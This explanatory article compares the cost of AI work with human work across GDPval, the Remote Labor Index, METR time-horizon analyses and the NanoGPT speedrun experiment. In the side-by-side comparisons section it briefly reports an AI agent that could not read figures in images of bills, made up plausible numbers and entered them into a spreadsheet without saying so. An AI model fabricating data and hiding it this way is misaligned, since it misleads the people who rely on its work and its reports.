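Several other simplifications make AI look worse than it is. The formula includes a review cost only for AI, though employers often review human work too. If every human deliverable, including the redone ones, also needed an $86 check, GPT-5's one-try ratio would be 1.24. Reviewers may also get faster as they become used to a task, and an expert who asks for a second draft can explain what was wrong with the first. Patwardhan and colleagues say their repeated-tries ratio is too harsh for this reason, but it could also be too generous because a model often fails the same task repeatedly.

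GPT-5's 1.18 is also biased in the other direction, because it comes from multiplying an average failure rate by an average cost. The models won most often on tasks that take under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so the redos fall disproportionately on the expensive tasks. Suppose half the tasks cost $100 and GPT-5 does well enough on 59% of them, while the other half cost $622 and it does well enough on 19%. The averages are still $361 and 39%, but the redos now cost $272 per task instead of $220, and the saving almost disappears. These figures are invented, so they show only the direction of the error. A firm could avoid much of the problem by giving the AI only the shorter tasks.

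GDPval's prompts also contain more background than most real requests. When the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. A manager would have to spend time writing the fuller prompts, and the formula doesn't include the cost of that time.

GDPval's tasks leave out physical work and work that depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) notes that GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations and estimates that its tasks cost over $500,000 to write, which helps explain why there are few studies like it. A ratio of 2 or 3 is a reasonable estimate for well-specified computer work, but there isn't much reason to apply it to the whole economy.

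### Other side-by-side comparisons

Most other studies that give people and AI the same tasks report only the cost gap before experts check the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* gave 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to four AI agents and 48 freelancers hired on Upwork, with three freelancers per task. Programs checked the results at several stages. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task, about 26 times the cost of an open-source agent running on GPT-4o ($0.94) and 10 times the cost of the same agent on Claude Sonnet 4 ($2.39).

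The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans', and nobody estimated the cost of reviewing their work. Some of their failures would also have been expensive to catch. One agent couldn't read the figures in images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

GDPval's formula gives a rough estimate of how review would change the result. If half of the $2.39 agent's outputs are usable, and review costs 24% of the human price, as it does in GDPval, each task would cost $2.39 for the run, $5.90 for review and $12.40 for redoing the unusable outputs. The AI would then be 1.2 times cheaper than the human, down from 10 times.

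Some of the freelancers used AI themselves, which gives a little direct evidence about checking. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging the output. The slowdown is weak evidence because only about a quarter of the 48 people used AI, and a quarter of those handed over the whole task. That leaves roughly three people, who may also have been less skilled to begin with.

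Before the cost of checking, the gap is much wider for research calculations in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. At $100 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $800, or more than 260 times as much.

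With so few failures, redos add almost nothing to this cost, but review still could. If a physicist paid at the same rate spent an hour checking each answer, the total would be about $103 and the AI would be about 8 times cheaper. That is still a much larger saving than on GDPval, because an hour of checking is short compared with a day of work. The saving depends heavily on how long an answer takes to check compared with how long it takes to find, and many calculations can be checked in a small fraction of the time.

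### Comparing AI with an expert who uses AI

All of GDPval's ratios compare AI with an expert working without it. Many professionals now use AI, so one objection is that the comparison should be with an expert who does. That expert is faster and probably does better work, so full automation would save less.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the 220 public GDPval tasks. An AI judge compared each deliverable with one by an expert who had worked without AI. If the model won or tied, they credited it with the value of the expert's time at the occupation's median wage. If it lost, they credited it with nothing. They then subtracted the cost of the run, which averaged $1.92. With occupations weighted by their share of the economy, the average net value was $72.27 per task.

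They then replaced each expert's deliverable and working time with those of a different expert, who had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 through a chat window. The net value fell by 70%, to about $22 per task. These experts took about 23% less time, so there was less human time to save, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as before.

Similar changes would remove most of the saving in GDPval's formula. If a model wins or ties 80% of the time, and trying it once before turning to an expert is 2.3 times cheaper than using the expert alone, that ratio would fall to 1.1 if the expert's cost fell by 23% to $278 and the model's share of wins and ties halved to 40%. This estimate is rough because the changes come from a different model and a different weighting of tasks.

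Zeinali and colleagues didn't subtract the cost of reviewing GLM 5.2's work. GDPval's reviewers cost about $47 an hour, so $22 would pay for 28 minutes of review, but graders took 109 minutes on average. With a review that long, giving these tasks to GLM 5.2 would probably cost more than leaving them with an expert who uses AI.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the 70%. Different people produced the two sets of expert work, so differences between them could explain part of the change. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, although GDPval's human graders agreed with one another about as often. GLM 5.2 is also not among the strongest models, and a better model's results might drop less against an assisted expert. When GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert's work, it finished in about 84% less time.

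A firm whose staff don't use AI should compare the cost of AI with that of an expert working alone, because that is what it pays for now. If its staff already use AI, the firm has made much of the saving and should count only what full automation would add. In GDPval's one-try workflow, an expert uses AI by either accepting a finished draft or starting again from nothing, which may not be the best way to use it. An expert who asks for help with particular steps and corrects the output along the way may save more than either ratio indicates.

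## What share of paid freelance projects can AI deliver for less?

GDPval estimates human costs from median wages. Freelance projects usually have a price that a client actually paid, so researchers can score an AI's work by how much of that money it would have earned.

The SWE-Lancer benchmark of early 2025 was an earlier attempt to measure how much paid freelance work AI can do. In some jobs, a model had to fix a bug or add a feature, and it earned the job's full price if its code passed a set of tests. In others, it acted as the manager and earned the full price if it chose the same proposal as the real manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, earning about $400,000 of a possible $1 million. That total is a little high, because a model could earn the full price of a manager job without writing any code. The jobs were also all in software, where AI is strong and automatic tests can check much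 of the work.

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 finished projects in 23 categories, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, logos, web games and music. Each has a brief, any input files, and the deliverable a professional produced.

| | Price | Working time |
|---|---|---|
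| Mean | $632.60 | 28.9 hours |
| Median | $200 | 11.5 hours |
| Largest | $22,500 | 450 hours |

The mean price divided by the mean hours is about $22 an hour, which is slightly below the US median wage and about a third of the median for software developers, so AI is being compared with fairly cheap human labor. The professionals reported the prices and hours themselves, and some prices are their estimates of what redoing the work would cost. Most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years, and the prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so the same work would probably cost somewhat more today.

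An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces one deliverable. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the human's. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders did. This is probably because most of the early failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

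### Dollars earned and autoflation

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation, so Mazeika and colleagues also use two money measures. One of them, dollars earned, is the sum of the human prices of the projects that an agent completes acceptably, up to a maximum of $143,991.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of them, but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total pay on offer. Those six projects paid about $290 each, less than half the average project price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858.

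Dollars earned doesn't subtract what the AI costs to run. Autoflation does. It is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when each one goes to the cheapest producer whose work is acceptable. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the human's price for each project.
2. Find the cost of each AI run that produced an acceptable deliverable, and treat every failed run as infinitely expensive.
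3. Choose the lowest of these costs, which will be the human's price if every AI failed.
4. Add up the chosen costs, divide by the sum of the human prices, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose a client needs three projects, and one AI agent attempts all of them:

| Project | Human price | Cost of the AI run | Is the AI's work acceptable? | Cheapest acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | Yes | $5 |
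| Data dashboard | $300 | $10 | Yes | $10 |
| Animated video | $1,600 | $15 | No | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | $30 | | $1,615 |

The automation rate is 67%, and the agent earns $400, or 20% of the money. Autoflation is 1 − 1,615 / 2,000, or about 19%. The video saves the client nothing because they still have to pay a freelancer $1,600 for it. Autoflation would be the same if the failed attempt had cost one cent. It would rise only to 20% if all three runs were free, but to 98.5% if the video were acceptable.

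A real client would also have paid $15 for the failed video, but autoflation ignores the cost of failed runs. When several agents attempt a project, autoflation counts only the cheapest success, so testing another agent can raise it but never lower it. Mazeika and colleagues show their autoflation results only in a chart, but the agents' earnings imply that autoflation was between about 1% and 5% in October 2025. The low end is what Manus would have saved by itself, and the high end assumes that no two agents completed the same project.

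### From six projects to about 99

Automation rates have risen quickly since then. The table combines the original results, those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2. The Center built the index with the company Scale AI. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Agent or model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
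|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

(Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covers only the 218 projects it had finished when US export controls interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).)

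Some of the increase comes from better tools and more time. In 2025, one of the main setups stopped agents after an hour by default. For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when the work needed one, and a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticized each draft and sent it back for revision. The table therefore doesn't cleanly compare the models, although a client cares only about whether the whole system works.

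Fable 5.2's score is more than double Fable 5.1's, and its tokens cost 20% less, though it may use more of them.

### Estimating the saving today

In the original tests, an AI run cost $2.34 on average, 0.4% of the average project's price, and never more than $30. Runs have probably become much more expensive since then. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and intended most runs to stay below these caps. Neither the Center's update nor Anthropic's results table gives an average run cost or a new autoflation figure, so the saving from Fable 5.2 has to be estimated.

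The next table assumes that Fable 5.2 attempts every project and succeeds on 41.3% of them, that the projects it succeeds on have the same average price as the whole set, and that every run costs the same. The last column adds $50 per deliverable for an hour of review.

| Cost of each run | Autoflation | Saving after paying for failed runs | Saving after failed runs and review |
|---|---|---|---|
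| $10 | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| $50 | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| $150 | 32% | 18% | 10% |

The cost of running the AI hardly mattered in 2025, but it could matter a lot now. At $150 per run, autoflation would be nearly twice what a client would save after paying for failed runs, even before counting the cost of review.

The assumption about average prices also matters, because Manus succeeded mostly on cheap projects. If Fable 5.2's successes were still worth only about $290 each, runs at $150 would cost more in total than they saved. That $290 figure is probably too low, because the Center found that newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and longer projects generally have higher prices. However, the Center made that finding before Fable 5.2 came out.

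Leaving out the cost of review, trying the AI on a project is worthwhile only if the human price is above the cost-of-pass. This threshold is about $363 at $150 per run and $121 at $50 per run. Half of RLI's projects cost $200 or less, so at $150 per run a client should send at least half of them straight to a freelancer. Choosing projects this way would save more than the table shows.

### Finding the acceptable deliverables

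Autoflation is calculated as if the client knew in advance which agent would succeed on which project. In practice, someone has to check the deliverables, and in 2025 the cost of checking them would have offset nearly all of the saving.

Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge one deliverable, which costs about $4.20 at the $22 an hour that RLI's freelancers earned. If Manus's runs cost the average $2.34, running Manus on all 240 projects and checking each result once would have cost about $1,565. The acceptable deliverables were worth $1,720, so the client would have saved about $155, or 0.1% of the price of the bundle. If the reviewer cost $50 an hour, the client would have lost about $1,100.

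At a success rate of 41.3%, the client would check between two and three deliverables for each acceptable one, compared with 40 for Manus. But each check will probably take longer. Mazeika and colleagues, who told their evaluators to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, expect review times to rise as the flaws become harder to spot.

Their evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which a client wouldn't have. The researchers then rechecked every deliverable the evaluators had marked as a success, which makes the results more reliable but adds even more review than a typical buyer would pay for.

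Using an AI reviewer would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that it was far too lenient with newer models. The Center built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them, and adjusted its pass mark until its average score for four earlier models matched the human one. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Acceptable according to humans | Acceptable according to the AI judge |
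|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge had approved every deliverable that the humans accepted, about 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables and 56% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it approved would have been unacceptable. A client relying on it would therefore have paid for a lot of bad work. The judge was much better at ranking the models, so it could still help a client choose one.

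In one case, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, but the pictures looked good because GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover the model's flaws, and AI judges are still weak at operating 3D software.

### Client communication and revisions

RLI's automation rate covers only some kinds of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients, working in a team or using a client's live systems, such as tutoring, project management and testing a company's website. AI would probably do worse on much of this work. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the automation rate. It's unclear which exclusion affects the rate more.

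The projects are also one-off jobs, and doing them well is different from replacing an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Even for one-off jobs, a freelancer's price often also covers asking questions, showing drafts and making changes, because clients may not know exactly what they want. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief contained everything necessary and told the agents not to ask questions. A client who wanted the same results from an AI would have to spend time writing an equally complete brief, and neither money measure includes the cost of that time.

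However, RLI probably understates AI's performance because it doesn't include client revisions. If a floor plan is good except for one serious mistake, a client would normally ask for a correction, but RLI counts the project as a failure. The critic agent in the July tests could catch some of these mistakes, but it had only the brief and couldn't ask the client. If one round of client feedback fixed a quarter of Fable 5.2's failed deliverables, its automation rate would rise from 41% to 56%. The client would have to pay for the extra run and spend time explaining the mistakes, but on an average project this would still cost far less than hiring a freelancer to start again.

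## Does AI work cost more per hour as tasks get longer?

AI runs on RLI's freelance projects have probably become much more expensive since 2025. But people also cost more when jobs get longer, so AI's price advantage shrinks only if the cost of a run grows faster than the length of the task. If the tasks an AI can do become three times as long and the cost of a run triples, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same.

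Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that the most capable models probably cost more per hour as tasks get longer. He defines the hourly cost as the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working time.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's numbers come from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart shows how each model's 50% horizon grows as the budget per task rises, counting runs that exceed the budget as failures. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The AI curves flatten out until spending more barely increases the horizon.

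Ord marks two points on each AI curve:

- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Below this budget, doubling the money more than doubles the horizon, and above it, doubling the money less than doubles the horizon.
- The saturation point is where the curve has become so flat that 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord says this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

A human engineer cost $120 an hour at best. At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, nearly three times as much as the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its budget per task rose about 24 times, from about $10 to $240, for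 a horizon 2.7 times longer.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows when AI can first do tasks of a given length, but affordable use will come later, and the delay will keep growing.

Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart included few models, and he didn't calculate a trend or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves also jump at the end because the models didn't answer until their budget had almost run out, so an apparent plateau may hide progress. Most seriously, METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, and Ord suspected these estimates were several times too high. If o3's true price was a fifth of the estimate, it cost $70 an hour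 at its full horizon, well below the engineer's $120. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars and covers more models, shows the same pattern but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

Even if Ord is right about new models, the delay before AI can do a particular task for less than a human could be short. All the models he compared were state of the art at release, as Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that cost $350 an hour would cost less than the engineer within six to eight months.

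### The case that the cost ratio hasn't risen

Anders Cairns Woodruff (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in a LessWrong reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. He used METR's data on individual runs. For each model, he took the completed tasks that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon and divided the cost of each run by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio for frontier models was about 3%, and it didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's human price of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of equivalent human work.

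He also calculated how fast horizons grow if a buyer refuses to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost. The chance that a run is both successful and affordable is:

p(success and affordable) = p(success) × p(affordable, if successful)

The affordable horizon is the longest task that AI has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given budget. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at one-quarter, one-eighth or one-thirty-second of the human cost. At Ord's human price, the strictest cap allows $3.75 for work that takes a human an hour.

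This result is hard to reconcile with a growing delay. If a cap halved every model's horizon, for example, affordable AI would reach each task length one doubling time, or about three months, after the best AI did, and that delay would stay the same as horizons grew. However, some models drop out under the stricter caps, so the trends under those caps depend on fewer models.

Woodruff thinks Ord's hourly costs are too high because Ord divides the budget needed to reach a given 50% horizon by the length of that horizon, even though the budget also has to cover longer tasks. METR calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon also raise it.

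Suppose an AI always costs $5 per hour-equivalent, and it must complete some four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. Those tasks cost $20 each, so the budget has to be at least $20. Ord's method divides that $20 by 1.6 hours to get $12.50 an hour, 2.5 times the true cost.

The gap is bigger in METR's data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of over $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, Woodruff found that Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. This is probably partly because the budget has to cover unusually expensive runs, while a typical run stops long before the limit. An error that varies this much between models could also create a false trend. Ord's trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, the models METR priced using o1's rates.

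Woodruff's figures are the better guide to what an ordinary task costs, but Ord is right that pushing one model close to its limit quickly gets expensive. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget beyond which a human is better value.

### What the 3% figure leaves out

Woodruff's 3% figure covers only successful runs, which may be cheaper than average. At the 50% horizon, there is about one failure for every success, so the AI's cost per success is 6% of the human cost if failures cost as much as successes, and 18% if they cost five times as much. When Woodruff included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive. It hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

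These estimates assume that the buyer can keep retrying until the AI succeeds. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying often wouldn't help. If the AI tries each task once and a person does the half that it fails, the total cost is 53% of the cost of having people do all the tasks. Doubling the cost of the AI would raise this only to 56%. For this buyer, the AI's success rate matters far more than whether its hourly cost is rising.

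The 3% also depends on estimated prices. Woodruff had only a total token count for most runs, so he multiplied it by the average of each model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The tokens in that count would cost less than twice his estimate even if they were all output. The estimate can be too high by a much larger factor, because agents mostly reread cheap cached text. For example, this method would give $1.50 for the average SPELL run, which actually cost $0.34. Woodruff did check his estimates against a few runs with known costs and found them reasonable.

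The cost ratio depends more on which human the AI is compared with. METR's task lengths come from people who were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same gap applied here and both groups earned the same hourly wage, an AI that cost 3% as much as a newcomer would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer. The AI would still be cheaper, but the cost of review and failures could easily cancel the remaining saving.

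The most recent part of the horizon trend is the least certain. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake in March, and the correction cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

### Retries and the half-life model

Ord and Woodruff disagree about the cost of tasks near a model's horizon. On much longer tasks, so many attempts could fail that completing one would be expensive even if each attempt were cheap.

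Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these failures. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This would make sense if long tasks consist of many steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success then halves with each half-life, h:

p(success) = 2^(−t / h)

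Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Now suppose each attempt costs c per hour-equivalent and a person costs w per hour. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives:

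AI cost per success = c × t × 2^(t / h)

human cost = w × t

The human's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the AI's grows exponentially. The two are equal when:

t = h × log₂(w / c)

Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used this model to estimate which tasks are worth giving to an AI. In the main example, an agent takes 80 steps per hour-equivalent at $0.22 each, so c is $17.60. The half-life is five hours, and a person costs $150 an hour. An attempt at an eight-hour task costs $141 and succeeds 33% of the time, so each success costs $427, compared with $1,200 for the person. The AI breaks even at about 15.5 hours. On a 40-hour task, it succeeds once in 256 attempts, and each success costs about $180,000, compared with $6,000 for the person. (These figures leave out review and the extra cost of longer histories, which Stakenborg includes.)

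Stakenborg concludes that cheaper AI does little to offset this exponential growth. In the formula, halving the price of an attempt raises the break-even length by one half-life, from 15.5 to 20.5 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to 31 hours. But Stakenborg's price per attempt is nearly 12% of the human's price. At Woodruff's 3%, the AI would break even at about 25 hours.

If every attempt also needs a review that costs 15% as much as having a person do the task, the break-even point in Stakenborg's example falls further, from 15.5 to 9.5 hours. With that review, it would be only 13.7 hours even if the AI were free.

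### Gentler curves for long tasks

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, which adds a parameter k to the model:

p(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more successes on very long tasks but fewer on very short ones.

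METR's own logistic curve, p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β) in this notation, also falls more slowly than the half-life model on long tasks. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio at the edge of the range Kwa and colleagues observed. The half-life model predicts about a third. The table compares the cost per success under all three curves, using Stakenborg's prices and five-hour horizon, again without review.

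| Task length | Human | Constant half-life | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $20 | $23 | $21 |
| 4 hours | $600 | $123 | $129 | $127 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $353 | $366 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,134 | $1,183 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $2,496 | $2,450 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,224 | $7,867 | $6,336 |

The three curves give similar costs up to eight hours, but at 40 hours the half-life model gives a cost more than 20 times higher than the other two. With those two curves, the AI breaks even at 33 to 38 hours instead of 15.5. Their cost per hour-equivalent still rises with task length, but much more slowly.

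But the gentler curves could underestimate the number of retries needed. Ord pointed out in his original paper that averaging easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's with β of 1 or less can always come from such a mixture. If it does, the hard tasks would still need exponentially more attempts as they got longer, but the average success rate would not show this.

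Some evidence suggests that tasks do differ in this way. Zhao reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success at different lengths within particular families of tasks, which should reduce the mixing. The half-life pattern fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success dropped sharply beyond a certain length, with strong models staying nearly perfect until then. A buyer should therefore test an agent on longer versions of the actual job, because an average curve could give a badly wrong estimate of where its costs start to rise.

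### Splitting and resuming long tasks

All these calculations assume that a failed attempt is worthless and the agent has to start again. If someone can split the task into n equal parts and check each one, a failure means redoing only that part. Under the half-life model, the cost becomes:

AI cost per success = (c + v) × t × 2^(t / (n × h))

where v is the cost of checking per hour-equivalent. The next table applies this to a 24-hour task with Stakenborg's prices. Each check costs 15% as much as having a person do the part, or $22.50 per hour-equivalent.

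| Number of parts | Length of each | Attempts per part | Running only | Running and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 27.9 | $11,767 | $26,811 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3.0 | $1,280 | $2,917 |
| 6 | 4 hours | 1.7 | $735 | $1,676 |
| 12 | 2 hours | 1.3 | $557 | $1,270 |

A person would cost $3,600 for the 24-hour task, so splitting it into just three parts would make the AI cheaper. Stakenborg also adds $15 for each handoff between parts, which would come to only $165 for the twelve-part version. In Stakenborg's table, a four-hour task costs about $195, including review, so six of them would cost $1,169, or about a third of the human's cost. Yet Stakenborg estimates, more pessimistically, that splitting a 24-hour task brings the AI's cost down to about one to two times the human's.

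Splitting a task may also make each part easier. In Zhao's experiments, a small model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An agent given only the material for its own part might therefore do better than the half-life model predicts.

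Many long tasks don't split this neatly. METR tries to choose tasks that can't be trivially divided, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals another problem. It would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A check halfway through a design or a research project may miss a bad decision whose effects appear only later.

The exponential growth disappears if the agent can resume from the point of failure. With a half-life of five hours, an agent fails about once every 7.2 hours of human-equivalent work. Suppose a person notices each failure immediately and spends half an hour, or $75, putting the agent back on track. A 24-hour task then has an average of 3.3 failures and costs about $672, including $422 for running the agent. That is $28 per hour of human-equivalent work, the same rate as for a 40-hour task.

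If nobody notices the failure until the end, a person may still be able to use part of the work. In Stakenborg's example, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $141 and fails 67% of the time. If a person then has to start from scratch, the average total cost is $945. If the failed attempt saves the person 70% of the work, the average falls to $382, less than the $427 it would cost to keep retrying until the agent succeeds.

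## At what budget does a human become the better buy?

Some work doesn't simply succeed or fail, so the cost-of-pass doesn't help the buyer. For example, an engineer might make a program 3% faster in one week and another 2% faster the next, and the buyer has to decide when to stop paying. The buyer needs two curves, one for a person and one for an AI agent, that show how good a result each reaches at every level of spending.

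### Where the curves cross and where their slopes match

METR summarizes such a pair with the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. The budget should cover everything the work needs, including wages, tokens and computers for running experiments.

Suppose an engineer makes a program 1% faster for every $1,000 spent, while an agent makes it faster by 4% times the square root of the amount spent in thousands of dollars. The agent's gains come quickly at first and then slow down.

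| Spent | Engineer's gain | Agent's gain | What the engineer would charge for the agent's gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 4% | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | 4% | 8% | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $9,000 | 9% | 12% | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| $16,000 | 16% | 16% | $16,000 | $0 |
| $25,000 | 25% | 20% | $20,000 | −$5,000 |

The curves cross at $16,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A firm that can hire both should stop paying the agent much earlier, at $4,000, where the two slopes are equal and another dollar buys as much from the engineer as from the agent. Between $4,000 and $16,000, the agent is still ahead in total, but each extra dollar buys more from the engineer.

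METR calls the $4,000 that the firm has saved by then the cost saving. In general:

cost saving = the largest value, over all budgets x, of (human cost of the agent's result at x) − x

With $16,000 to spend, either the agent or the engineer alone gains 16%. Spending $4,000 on the agent and then $12,000 on the engineer gains 20%, if the engineer can still find improvements at the same rate after the agent finishes.

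### METR's NanoGPT experiment

In July 2026, METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated what a 1% speedup costs when humans do the work. Two prolific contributors described six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge also estimated the effort behind each record from its code. The judge's estimates were too low on the six records with known hours, so METR raised them all by 58%, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

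Six agents, each running on a different model, then tried to improve on record 78, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR chose a recent record because agents that started from an older one had reused later improvements from memory.

Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with horizons of about $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 was second, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. People would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

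Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of a typical run by less than a third. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by keeping all 32 chips available throughout. But cheaper experiments wouldn't have raised the horizons much either. People would charge $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup, so an agent that never achieves more than that speedup can't have a horizon above $3,750, even if its runs cost nothing.

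Some of the speedups were also of little use. The contest's maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster code for loading data, but would have rejected changes that fitted the exact finishing line too closely. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If only those changes counted, the horizons would be at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that even the full horizons are far smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

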